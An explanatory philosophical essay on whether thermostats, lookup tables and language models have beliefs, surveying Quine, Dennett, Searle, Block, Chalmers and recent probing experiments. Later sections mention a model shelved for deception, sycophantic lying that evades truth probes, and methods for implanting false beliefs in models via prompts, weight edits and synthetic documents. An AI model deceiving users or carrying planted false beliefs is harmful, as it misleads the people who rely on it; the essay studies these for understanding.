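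Lewis's solution was to add a form of charity under which the better scheme assigns attitudes that would be "reasonable for one who has lived the life that he has lived". If Martha has read nothing that rules out a sighted poet, the first scheme's attitudes are more reasonable, so that scheme is correct. If several schemes remain equally good, there is no fact about which is right. Lewis didn't expect this to happen in any serious way. He wrote in 1974 that a proof that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. Elliott notes that Lewis gave little argument that the constraints would be enough and said little about what they were.

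### What "reasonable" adds

Davidson and Lewis both think that charity helps to make an interpretation correct. A detective's assumption that suspects usually act sensibly is different, because it may help her find the murderer but plays no part in making someone the murderer. If charity were only a rule of thumb like hers, it would not help with indeterminacy, because it could only help us find an interpretation that was already correct. A physicalist who follows Davidson and Lewis has to explain what "reasonable" means.

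Part of the explanation needs no mental words. The laws of probability and the rule of maximising expected value are mathematical, and Lewis can require a scheme to follow them. This already rules out a scheme on which Martha wants to get wet but goes about it in exactly the wrong way. Lewis also preferred schemes on which people think about natural properties, such as green, rather than gerrymandered ones, such as grue. That preference requires a distinction between natural and gerrymandered properties, which may be primitive but is not mental.

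However, mathematics does not determine which desires are reasonable. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who wants a saucer of mud and can't say what would be good about it. He could still maximise expected value. To exclude such desires in most cases, Lewis could add a list of what people usually want and come to believe in various circumstances. The list would contain mental words, but he could define them together with the rest of the theory, as he did with belief and desire. The list would describe human beings rather than set a standard for what is reasonable, and it would be a poor guide to creatures whose wants are very different from ours.

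If nobody can write such a list, "reasonable" remains an undefined normative term, though not obviously a mental one. This would defeat the project of translating belief talk into physical language, but not the minimal claim that the physical facts settle the mental facts. Under any fixed standard of what is reasonable, two people whose brains, histories and surroundings are physically alike get the same interpretation.

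But people use different standards. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also mention evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. If two people disagree about what it is reasonable to believe or want, they may interpret Martha differently, and neither could show from her brain or her past that their own standard is right.

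A physicalist could say that one standard is correct, but he would have to explain what makes it so. Or he could say that the only attitudes Martha definitely has are those she has by every sensible standard. If she is standing in a downpour with her umbrella up, her belief that it is raining would almost certainly be one of them, but a degree of belief of exactly 0.25 that it will rain tomorrow probably would not.

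## What each account says about machines

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a new AI model after tests found more deception, among other problems. A swindler deceives by saying something he thinks is false because he wants his victim to believe it. A road sign with the wrong distance misleads drivers, but it doesn't deceive them in this way. If the model literally deceived people, it had beliefs, including some about what those people would believe, and it wanted something.

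Testers could avoid the question of machine belief by detecting false statements regardless of what the model believes, an option mentioned in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). They could then count false statements, but they couldn't separate lies from honest mistakes, such as naming a prime minister who has since left office. To do that, they would have to know what it would take for a machine to believe something, and physicalists disagree about that.

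### Quine's test applied to a computer

Quine did not discuss machines in the first of his 1980 lectures, but his test can be adapted to them. A computer has no physiology, so instead of a reasonably short physiological description of a mental state, we can look for a short description of the hardware or program. This seems to be in the spirit of the test, as long as the description contains no mental terms.

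Single states are easier to describe in a computer than in a person. Nobody can record everything that happens in Martha's brain when she notices the rain, but an engineer can stop a program and read every number in its memory. The list of numbers might be very long, but if the program always does the same thing with the same input, the engineer can also describe the state briefly as the one this program reaches after that input.

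Machines raise the same difficulty about kinds. Suppose a simple program controls an awning and puts a 1 in a certain memory cell whenever a sensor gets wet. The description "that cell holds a 1" covers every state that we might call believing that it is raining. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no cell that anyone set aside for rain. An engineer could collect a thousand conversations in which the model seems to believe that it is raining, save its internal numbers each time, and join the thousand records with "or". So for a machine, someone could actually write out part of the either-or list that Quine wanted to exclude. The belief passes the test only if some much shorter description covers these states and leaves out the others, and engineers need experiments to find out whether one exists.

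Unlike human brains, language models can be copied exactly, so a description that works for one copy works for all of them. It may not work for another company's model.

A programmer could also cheat by naming the memory cell BELIEVES_RAIN. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested that they call such a part G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

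An awning passes Quine's test because its state has a very short description, but few people would say that it has beliefs. Passing is therefore little evidence that a machine has beliefs. Quine started with a supposed mental state that the mentalist thought he could already identify, and tested whether it was physically genuine. With machines, people disagree about which states, if any, to call beliefs, and the test doesn't settle that.

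Quotational reports don't settle whether machines have beliefs either. Because the believer needn't know any language, we can report that the awning believes "It's raining" as easily as Quine reported what a cat believes.

### A thermostat and a chess computer

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ascribed beliefs to very simple machines. In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), he described a thermostat that can believe only that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. Its only goal is for the room to be OK. It has no beliefs about its own beliefs.

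McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He thought it useful when it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it, and most useful when we know little about the machine's structure. He admitted that we can understand thermostats perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to them, but he included them to keep the theory general. Mathematicians similarly count 0 and 1 as numbers, although nobody needs arithmetic to deal with a set that has one member.

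The thermostat even fits a version of the small theory about Martha's umbrella. Cold air bends a metal strip, turning up the dial moves a contact, and the furnace switches on only when the two states combine. If belief and desire were no more than that, the thermostat would believe that the room is cold and want it to be warmer. But Lewis's definitions rely on all the platitudes, and most of them are false of the thermostat. Martha's belief that it is raining can combine with many different wants and leads her to other beliefs, while the bent strip can only switch the furnace on or off.

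John Searle objected to McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He thought that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to a "hunk of metal on the wall" must be false. McCarthy could reply that he had claimed very little for the thermostat, and that our surprise at the word "belief" shouldn't settle the question. But this makes the dispute partly about how to use the word, since Searle and McCarthy agreed about how thermostats work, and McCarthy did not claim that the thermostat had anything like Martha's state of mind.

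Daniel Dennett's example was a machine for which belief talk is useful. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), he distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do:

- From the *physical stance*, we work out what its circuits will do.
- From the *design stance*, we assume that it works as its designers intended and follow the program.
- From the *intentional stance*, we assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will make the most reasonable move.

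An opponent in the middle of a game can use only the intentional stance. Even the programmer may have to rely on it, because following the program step by step would take far too long.

In 1971 Dennett left open whether the computer *really* had beliefs and desires. The usual complaint is that the intentional stance is only a convenient fiction. His fullest answer came in "Real Patterns" (1991), where he used John Conway's Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each on or off, with a simple rule that determines which cells will be on at the next step. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. We can record what happens by listing the state of every cell at every step, which Dennett called the bit map. But it is much shorter to say that a glider is moving towards the bottom right corner. Keeling and Street (2026) explain in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence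 of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that, for Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map.

Dennett imagined a chess-playing computer made from a huge arrangement of cells in Conway's Game of Life. Someone who recognised that it was playing chess could ignore the cells and predict its next move from the position on the board. She would sometimes be wrong, but she would need far less calculation. Dennett thought that beliefs, in people as well as machines, are real in the sense that attributing them allows this kind of prediction.

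Dennett and Quine both tied the reality of a mental state to its having a short description. Quine required that description to be physiological, whereas Dennett allowed it to use the vocabulary of belief and desire. A designer once told Dennett that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, although no such rule was written in the program. The belief was visible in the program's games but might have no short description in terms of its code, in which case it would pass Dennett's test and fail Quine's.

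On Dennett's account, whether something has beliefs doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. Someone who could calculate the path of every particle would have no use for the intentional stance, but the pattern it describes would still be there. In "True Believers" (1981), he imagined Martians who could do this and who predicted exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he placed an order. They would still miss that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

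The thermostat is still a borderline case, because its design is so simple that attributing beliefs to it hardly shortens an explanation of what it does. Dennett also pointed out that the same device could control a tank of water instead of a room, so nothing in it makes its state a belief about rooms. He thought this indefiniteness shrinks as a machine gains more connections with its surroundings, but that there is no exact point at which real belief begins.

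### The Chinese room

Searle argued mainly against the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. He imagined that he knew no Chinese and was locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook. People outside pass in strings of symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which strings to pass back. He does not know that the incoming strings are questions, or that his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, but he does not understand a word. Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely because it runs a program.

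According to the *systems reply*, the whole system of man, rulebook and symbols may understand Chinese even though Searle, who is only one part of it, doesn't, just as a single neuron doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know what the symbols meant.

Searle's conclusion does not quite follow. A man who runs a program in his head may have two sets of beliefs in one body, one of which he may be unable to report in English. If somebody asked him in Chinese whether he understood Chinese, the answer would be yes. Searle found this idea absurd, but he needed an argument against it, because the dispute is over whether the Chinese answers express beliefs.

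Douglas Hofstadter and Dennett argued in 1981 that the story also misleads us about scale. If the rulebook were a language model with a trillion numbers in it, and each word took about two trillion additions and multiplications, Searle would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single word at one operation a second. This makes our impression of what such a system would understand hard to trust, but it does not show that the system would understand anything.

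The *robot reply* is closer to the accounts of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. If a computer controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbols might come to mean rain or hamburgers through their connections with these things. Searle replied that a camera would only send more symbols into the room. He also observed that people who give this reply abandon the claim he was attacking, because they require more than a program. Someone who explains content by causes or history can agree that a program is not enough and still think that a robot could have beliefs. Searle allowed that machines can think, since he regarded people as biological machines. He thought an artificial machine would need the same causal powers as a brain, but did not say what those powers are.

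### A table of every conversation

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in that time. Each time a judge types something, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends back the next line. Block thought this machine had the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

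If Block is right, we cannot infer that a machine has a mind from its behaviour alone, however good that behaviour is. We also have to know how the machine produces it.

One reply is that no such machine could exist. Suppose that the judge makes only 20 remarks and chooses each from just 1,000 possibilities. The table then needs a reply to each of 1,000^20, or 10^60, series of remarks, but the earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Anything that converses well for an hour must therefore work in some other way, so good conversation may still be excellent evidence of a mind. Block could accept this, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a machine that we could never build can still be a counterexample to a definition.

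The calculation also shows that a language model is not a table of this kind, because even a trillion numbers could not hold 10^60 separate replies. A model may repeat a passage it has memorised, but in a long conversation it must usually compute a reply that nobody stored. This removes one reason to deny that language models have beliefs, but it does not settle whether computing replies in this way amounts to believing.

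The following table applies five accounts to these machines. The thermostat's supposed belief is that the room is too cold. Each of the other machines has just answered sensibly when asked about the weather, and its supposed belief is that it is raining.

| Account | Thermostat | Block's table | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quine's test | Passes for one thermostat, since "the strip is bent this far" is short; this doesn't make the state a belief | Probably fails, since only a vast list covers the relevant entries | Open, since it depends on whether a short description covers the relevant internal states |
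| Functional definition | No, since the strip has one effect and most platitudes about belief don't fit it | No, since it has no separate beliefs and desires that combine to produce a reply | Open, since some internal states may play enough of the role |
| Biological function | No belief of its own, since designers gave the strip its job | No, since the programmers wrote each reply and nothing was learned | Arguable, since training resembles learning or selection, but perhaps only for predicting text |
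| Radical interpretation | Hardly, since many other interpretations fit its few movements equally well | Yes, if an interpretation has to fit only what it does and would do | Plausible where its answers form a stable pattern, doubtful where they change with the wording |
| Eliminativism | No, since nothing has beliefs and engineers don't need the word here | No, since looking up entries explains every reply | No, since a better theory of networks should replace belief talk, as it should for brains |

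On the biological function account, whether a machine's internal states mean anything depends on the machine's history. If someone typed a trillion numbers at random and happened to produce an exact copy of a language model, the copy's internal states would mean nothing, like those of the duplicate frog.

To apply a functional definition, an engineer has to look inside the model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out a procedure in which she takes an internal state that seems to represent something and checks whether it has the typical functions of a belief, a desire or an intention. If it has exactly one of these sets of functions, she classifies it as that attitude. The paper also argues that, in standard cases, the tools for finding such states are open to doubt outside the conditions in which researchers tested them.

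### Weights, running copies and characters

A language model takes in a piece of text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). The chatbot picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. What the model does with a text depends on its *weights*, the numbers that engineers adjust in training. They usually train it first to predict existing text, then to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly.

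If an AI system has beliefs, at least three things could be the believer: the weights, a copy of the model running on a particular machine, or the character the user seems to be talking to. *The Artificial Self* treats the model, the instance and the persona as different but coherent ways of drawing the boundaries of an AI's identity.

The weights are a poor candidate for what holds many of a chatbot's beliefs. Suppose Martha tells a chatbot her name, and it uses the name correctly ten minutes later. The weights have not changed, so if anything has come to believe that she is called Martha, it isn't the weights. The same weights also serve many conversations at once. The chatbot may explain in one why the earth is round and defend a flat earth in another, for a novelist who wants a speech for a character. If the weights believed whatever their outputs express, they would believe both that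 the earth is round and that it is flat.

A running copy seems a better candidate, because it at least processes Martha's words. But the philosopher Jonathan Birch pointed out in 2025 that a company may handle successive steps of one conversation in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. Many models also send different queries through different sub-networks. Birch concluded that the lasting companion in a conversation is an illusion. He argued that if a patient sees a different doctor each time, giving each one full transcripts of the earlier appointments doesn't make them the same doctor.

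Keeling and Street reply that the comparison is unfair, because two doctors have different brains and memories, while two copies of a model can be exact duplicates. They admit that this reply does not work when a company uses models of different sizes in one conversation. Their main answer to Birch is that the mind belongs to the character, which exists in the exchange between the user and the model rather than inside any one machine. In *The Princess Bride*, several men in turn play the Dread Pirate Roberts. Keeling and Street suggest that if the pirate had a mind at all, it could continue through these changes as long as each man carried on the pirate's plans and habits.

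Chalmers also looks for something that can move between machines. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes his comparison with an online shopping cart, which may also depend on computers in several places. The cart is still there when we come back to it, and nobody thinks it is an illusion just because no single computer contains it.

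This shows that something can persist, but a shopping cart has no beliefs. Keeling and Street use Dennett's account of patterns to argue for the beliefs. They begin with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from what she wants. But the queen does not have a mind of her own, because Callum can predict the game equally well from what Roberta wants and how she thinks the queen should behave. The two players' minds explain everything that we could explain by giving the characters minds too, and they also explain what happens when Roberta forgets the rules and Callum has to stop the game to remind her.

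Keeling and Street think a conversation with a chatbot involves no player like Roberta. They argue that the underlying model has no unified psychology, and cite early evidence that outside dialogues it behaves much like a model trained only to predict text. The character isn't just in the user's imagination either, since two users can make different predictions about whether a chatbot will refuse a request, and then find out who was right. Wilson, the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in the film *Cast Away*, is just imagined, so two people on the island would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks.

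The comparison with Wilson is partly convincing, but a character can help us predict text without existing. If we had read half of *Hamlet*, we could use Hamlet's wish for revenge to guess what comes next, then check our guess against the rest of the play. Keeling and Street would explain this by Shakespeare's mind, as they explain the queen by Roberta's. So their case depends heavily on whether a mindless model can take the author's place. If it can, they have to explain why the result is a new mind instead of a story with no author. They claim only that their view is plausible if interpretationism is true, and they don't argue for interpretationism itself.

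Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds used the idea of a character more cautiously in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023). They suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can describe the role in ordinary psychological words without assuming that the model has the corresponding states. Suppose a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. An honest human player would have had one object in mind all along, but the chatbot was playing the role of such a person and may not have had any object in mind.

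The same distinction matters for deception. An actor who plays a swindler does not deceive the audience. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, and that changing the context easily changes what they seem to believe. A model may therefore make a false statement in a test because the test reads like a story about a liar and the model is playing that role. Unlike the actor's audience, though, the person reading the statement may not know that the model is playing a role.

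### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever think the matter is much simpler. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the thesis that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They start with what they regard as a plain observation. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. They then add connections between mental notions:

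1. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it.
2. Anything that knows something also believes it.
3. Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
4. Anything that has intentions has goals.

They claim only that it is reasonable to rely on these connections unless there is strong evidence against them, not that the connections are true by definition.

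Critics often say that a language model is "just" autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* linen and cotton. They also deny that strange mistakes show the absence of a mind, since children say many strange things and plainly have minds. Both replies seem right, and a physicalist should welcome the point about money. Describing a thing's parts doesn't rule out its having beliefs unless we already assume that such parts can't make up a believer.

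Cappelen and Dever's starting point is more doubtful. Block's table would also output that Paris is the capital of France. They could say that the table understands the question too, or that finding the table would be strong evidence that it doesn't. But they also hold that the answers to their questions do not depend on any details of ChatGPT's inner workings. If finding a table inside would change our minds, then at least some of those details matter.

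Other philosophers deny that a chatbot's words mean anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that meaning requires, though it allows that their words seem meaningful and that people can learn truths from them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes a middle position, on which chatbots may lack communicative intentions but still produce meaningful language. In one of the paper's examples of a person saying something he didn't mean, a doctor misspeaks, and a nurse may then form a false belief about what he thinks. If words can have their meaning without the speaker's intention, a meaningful reply from a chatbot is not enough to show that it has beliefs.

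Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine how far one can explain chatbots without attributing beliefs to them. A photocopier has no beliefs, but the word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy still refers to Shakespeare, because the copy comes from something a person wrote. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even new sentences can inherit their meaning in this way. For example, a program might replace the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name from its files and produce "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false and may be new, but it is meaningful because its names and grammar come from human writing.

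New names are harder to explain. Suppose a chatbot invents a village, draws a map of it with keyboard characters, and calls one of the houses "Dunmarlow". No human writer used this name for that house, so the chatbot cannot have copied the connection between them. The connection is easy to explain if the chatbot intended to name the house. *Interpretationism* is the view that something has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have these attitudes. They stress that very simple creatures could have them too, and that having them requires neither intelligence nor consciousness.

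The argument fails if another explanation is equally good. One alternative is that the user gives the name its reference when she reads it on the map, as sailors might name an island after a word the wind seemed to have written in the sand. This is less convincing when the chatbot keeps using "Dunmarlow" for the same house before anyone has read the text.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in a paper whose published version appeared in 2026, divide the question in two. They first consider whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and apply five conditions from existing theories:

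- The states carry information about the world.
- They affect what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in ways that make sense in everyday psychology.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They arose through some process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue from laboratory findings that language models meet all five conditions. The condition about selection is perhaps the easiest to dispute. Training keeps changes that improve a model's performance, but at first this means only better predictions of text. They acknowledge that this stage does not directly reward a model for representing the world. A critic could therefore say that the model's states have the function of tracking which words follow "It's raining", not of tracking rain. Goldstein and Levinstein could reply that tracking the world may be the best way to predict what people write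 about it.

But something can represent without believing, as a map represents a town. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also consider whether language models are disposed to act in ways that promote goals. The test is whether what a model writes is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but inconclusive, and leave the question open. Their conclusion seems more secure than Cappelen and Dever's, because it does not depend on calling the model's output an answer before we know whether the model can act.

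Shanahan is more doubtful about a language model on its own. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, he argues that we ordinarily ascribe beliefs to creatures that deal with the world and can check their beliefs against it. He thinks a bare model that only predicts text cannot check beliefs in this way, but he allows that the word "believes" becomes more appropriate as engineers give models tools, cameras or bodies. By this standard, a system that searches a company's files, finds one missing and changes its plan has a better claim to beliefs than the bare model inside it. A functionalist would agree, since the larger system has more of the causes and effects we associate with belief.

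### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers proposed a way to use psychological words without first settling these disputes. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that p, under a suitable scheme of interpretation. He defines a *quasi-desire* in the same way. An interpretationist would call this belief, but Chalmers offers it only as a definition of a new word. Someone who thinks that real belief requires consciousness or a history of natural selection can therefore accept that a chatbot quasi-believes it is writing a program for Linux, which helps us predict which commands it will use.

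The definition of quasi-belief excludes some systems. If a chatbot's answers about Linux varied at random, no interpretation would fit them. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, even if they lack them on some subjects. A pattern that holds in ordinary conversations can still break down elsewhere, so a quasi-belief in one setting is not a safe guide to what a system will do in a very different one.

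*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" apply too widely. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. One could say that ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about the people it talked to, but it seems to differ in kind from a language model. Chalmers can reply that he did not try to draw that line, and that the two programs differ greatly in how many quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires they have and how well these fit together. The paper holds that we must eventually decide which systems have real beliefs and desires.

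How urgent this is depends on what we want to know. A company deciding whether to release a model can often settle for knowing whether it quasi-deceives users, because a user who loses her savings by relying on a false statement loses the same amount whether or not the model believed it was false. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, on one important view, whether something can be harmed depends on whether it has desires that can be satisfied or frustrated. Someone who wants to know whether shelving a model could harm the model itself can't find out from its quasi-desires alone.

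## What experiments on language models can show

Several accounts of belief leave open whether language models have beliefs, because that depends on what a model's internal states do and how stable its answers are. Experiments can provide evidence about both. Researchers can record the numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence. They can also change some of those numbers, or train the model on false statements, and see how its answers change.

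### How a probe works

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input and tries to recover one piece of information from them. To build a probe for truth, researchers

1. collect sentences that are uncontroversially true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and label them;
2. feed each sentence to the model and record its *activations*, the numbers it computes in response;
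3. fit a classifier that separates the activations for true sentences from those for false ones;
4. test the classifier on sentences they did not use to fit it.

A language model computes in stages called *layers*, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. Researchers usually record the last token's list because information flows from earlier tokens to later ones.

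The usual classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with (3, 1) and (4, 2) for two true sentences and (1, 3) and (2, 4) for two false ones. With weights of 1 and −1, both true sentences score 2 and both false ones score −2. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a *truth direction* if true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

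The probe receives the model's activations but not the sentence the model is processing. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

### What else a probe might find

If a probe works on new sentences, the activations contain some information that correlates with truth. But researchers need undisputed claims for their labels, and most undisputed truths are also easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would do just as well on the test.

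In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to train a classifier for truth without using statements labelled true or false. They looked for one that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1, with one clearly higher than the other, such as 0.9 and 0.1. But many properties besides truth pass this test. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they usually don't believe its negation.

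In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled sentences and got high accuracy, but their sentences included none with negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even when they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. They found Burns's method fragile too.

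More recent work suggests that this problem depends on which layers researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts classify negated facts almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but classify them well in the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers represent the association between "Paris" and "France" before the model has processed "not".

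*Social Priors* (2026) used a method designed to handle negation. The researchers fitted one truth direction to an unmodified model, Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. They then applied it unchanged to 15 models, including versions they had trained to accept the claims of one imaginary world and reject those of three others. In the median model, a true statement scored higher than a false one 96% of the time. Negating the claims moved the scores in the right direction in all 12 cases the researchers could test.

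Negation is only one way to distinguish truth from related properties. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which applies truth probes to models playing a role, warns that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. This is a serious worry for language models because their initial training rewards them for predicting likely text.

### Four conditions for something like belief

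A successful probe is not enough to call an internal representation belief-like, so Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that such a representation should meet. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers. This condition is close to Davidson's principle of charity, whereas Lewis's version would require reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that Lewis's version may be more attractive philosophically, but it is much harder to test, and they think true beliefs better explain why a model succeeds.

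*Coherence* requires that the apparent beliefs roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, and that they stay the same when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning. The method must also work for compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Here Herrmann and Levinstein draw on the decision theory of Ramsey and Savage, and on Davidson and Lewis.

*Use* requires that the representation help determine what the model writes, as a belief would. Everyday psychology and decision theory both treat beliefs as guides to action, and use is the condition closest to a functional definition. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple to stay dry in the rain. If researchers shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then picks the newspaper, those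 activations had some of the function of a belief.

Nobody ran that experiment, but Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a simpler one in 2023. They could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false by editing its activations along a truth direction. But they had asked the model to judge whether statements were true, so their result doesn't show that it uses the same representation when it plans a journey or writes a recipe.

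*Uniformity* requires that the same probe work for different subjects, such as cities, plants and numbers. This condition has the weakest basis in philosophy. A model might track truth in a different way for each subject, and neither Ramsey nor Davidson required inner representations. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt uniformity mainly for a practical reason: a uniform probe could show what a model believes about questions we can't answer ourselves.

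Current models seem to represent truth in only a partly uniform way. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and on several kinds of lying. The probes carried over well between most of these but failed on sycophantic lying, or lying to please the user. This failure matters because sycophancy is where we would most like to know whether a model believes what it says. The researchers also found some truth directions that work generally and others that work for only one kind of truth.

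None of the four conditions draws on Dretske's or Millikan's accounts, because none of them mentions a model's history.

### Implanting a false belief

In most tests of belief, what a model seems to believe is also true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) separated belief from truth by giving models false beliefs and studying the effects. They used 24 false claims and usually implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a model Meta has released for anyone to run. Some claims were plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022), and others were absurd to anyone who knows the subject (gravity follows an inverse cube law). One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

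The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim:

- *Prompting* puts the claim in the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. They wrote 20 versions with the help of another model and kept the most convincing.
- *Mechanistic editing* changes selected weights so that the model connects, for example, cakes with 450°F instead of 350°F.
- *Synthetic document finetuning* trains the model further on text that takes the claim for granted. They had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and similar documents, and mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

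They first tested whether a model used the claim without being reminded of it. For the claim about cakes, they asked for code for a smart oven, the safety rules of a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompting and document training worked well on most claims, but mechanistic editing did not. A model trained on the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

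These results may partly reflect what was in the documents, which the researchers based on a detailed description of a world where the claim was true. That description included some of the claim's implications, so a model may have read about some consequences instead of working them out.

The next tests challenged the claim. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim. Most of the document-trained models kept it unless it was one of the absurd claims, and they often tried to convince the second model.

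The researchers also tried four ways of lengthening Qwen3-32B's reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, on six of the claims. None consistently weakened the false beliefs either. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

The model with the false law of gravity behaved less consistently. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. If a person did this, we might hesitate to say either that she believed the law or that she didn't. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between believing".

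Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the claim was absurd. But the prompted models, unlike the document-trained ones, often gave up their claims under pressure. So this kind of probe does not distinguish a lasting belief from something more like going along with a story.

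A stricter test did find a difference. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tried to train a probe to separate all false claims from all true ones, including claims it had not seen in training. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only the most plausible ones implanted by document training, which were all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

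We should not conclude that the model secretly disbelieved the claims the probe caught. The researchers examined one such probe and found that it was partly responding to how hypothetical or ordinary a statement seemed. Their documents also contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, which may have left a trace.

The experiment rules out one alternative to belief, that the model's internal state tracks the truth about cakes, because such a state would not have changed. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that the state tracks likely text, because 40,000 documents that mention 450°F also make "450°F" a likely thing to write. The model's resistance in debate is better evidence, though a long argument in defence of a claim can also be likely text.

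*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the convenience of prompting with the effects of training. It trained a model to treat facts in a marked part of the prompt as though it had learned them from documents. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave up the resulting beliefs when challenged over several turns. Using a claim and holding on to it seem to be separate abilities in these models, though they usually go together in people.

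### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

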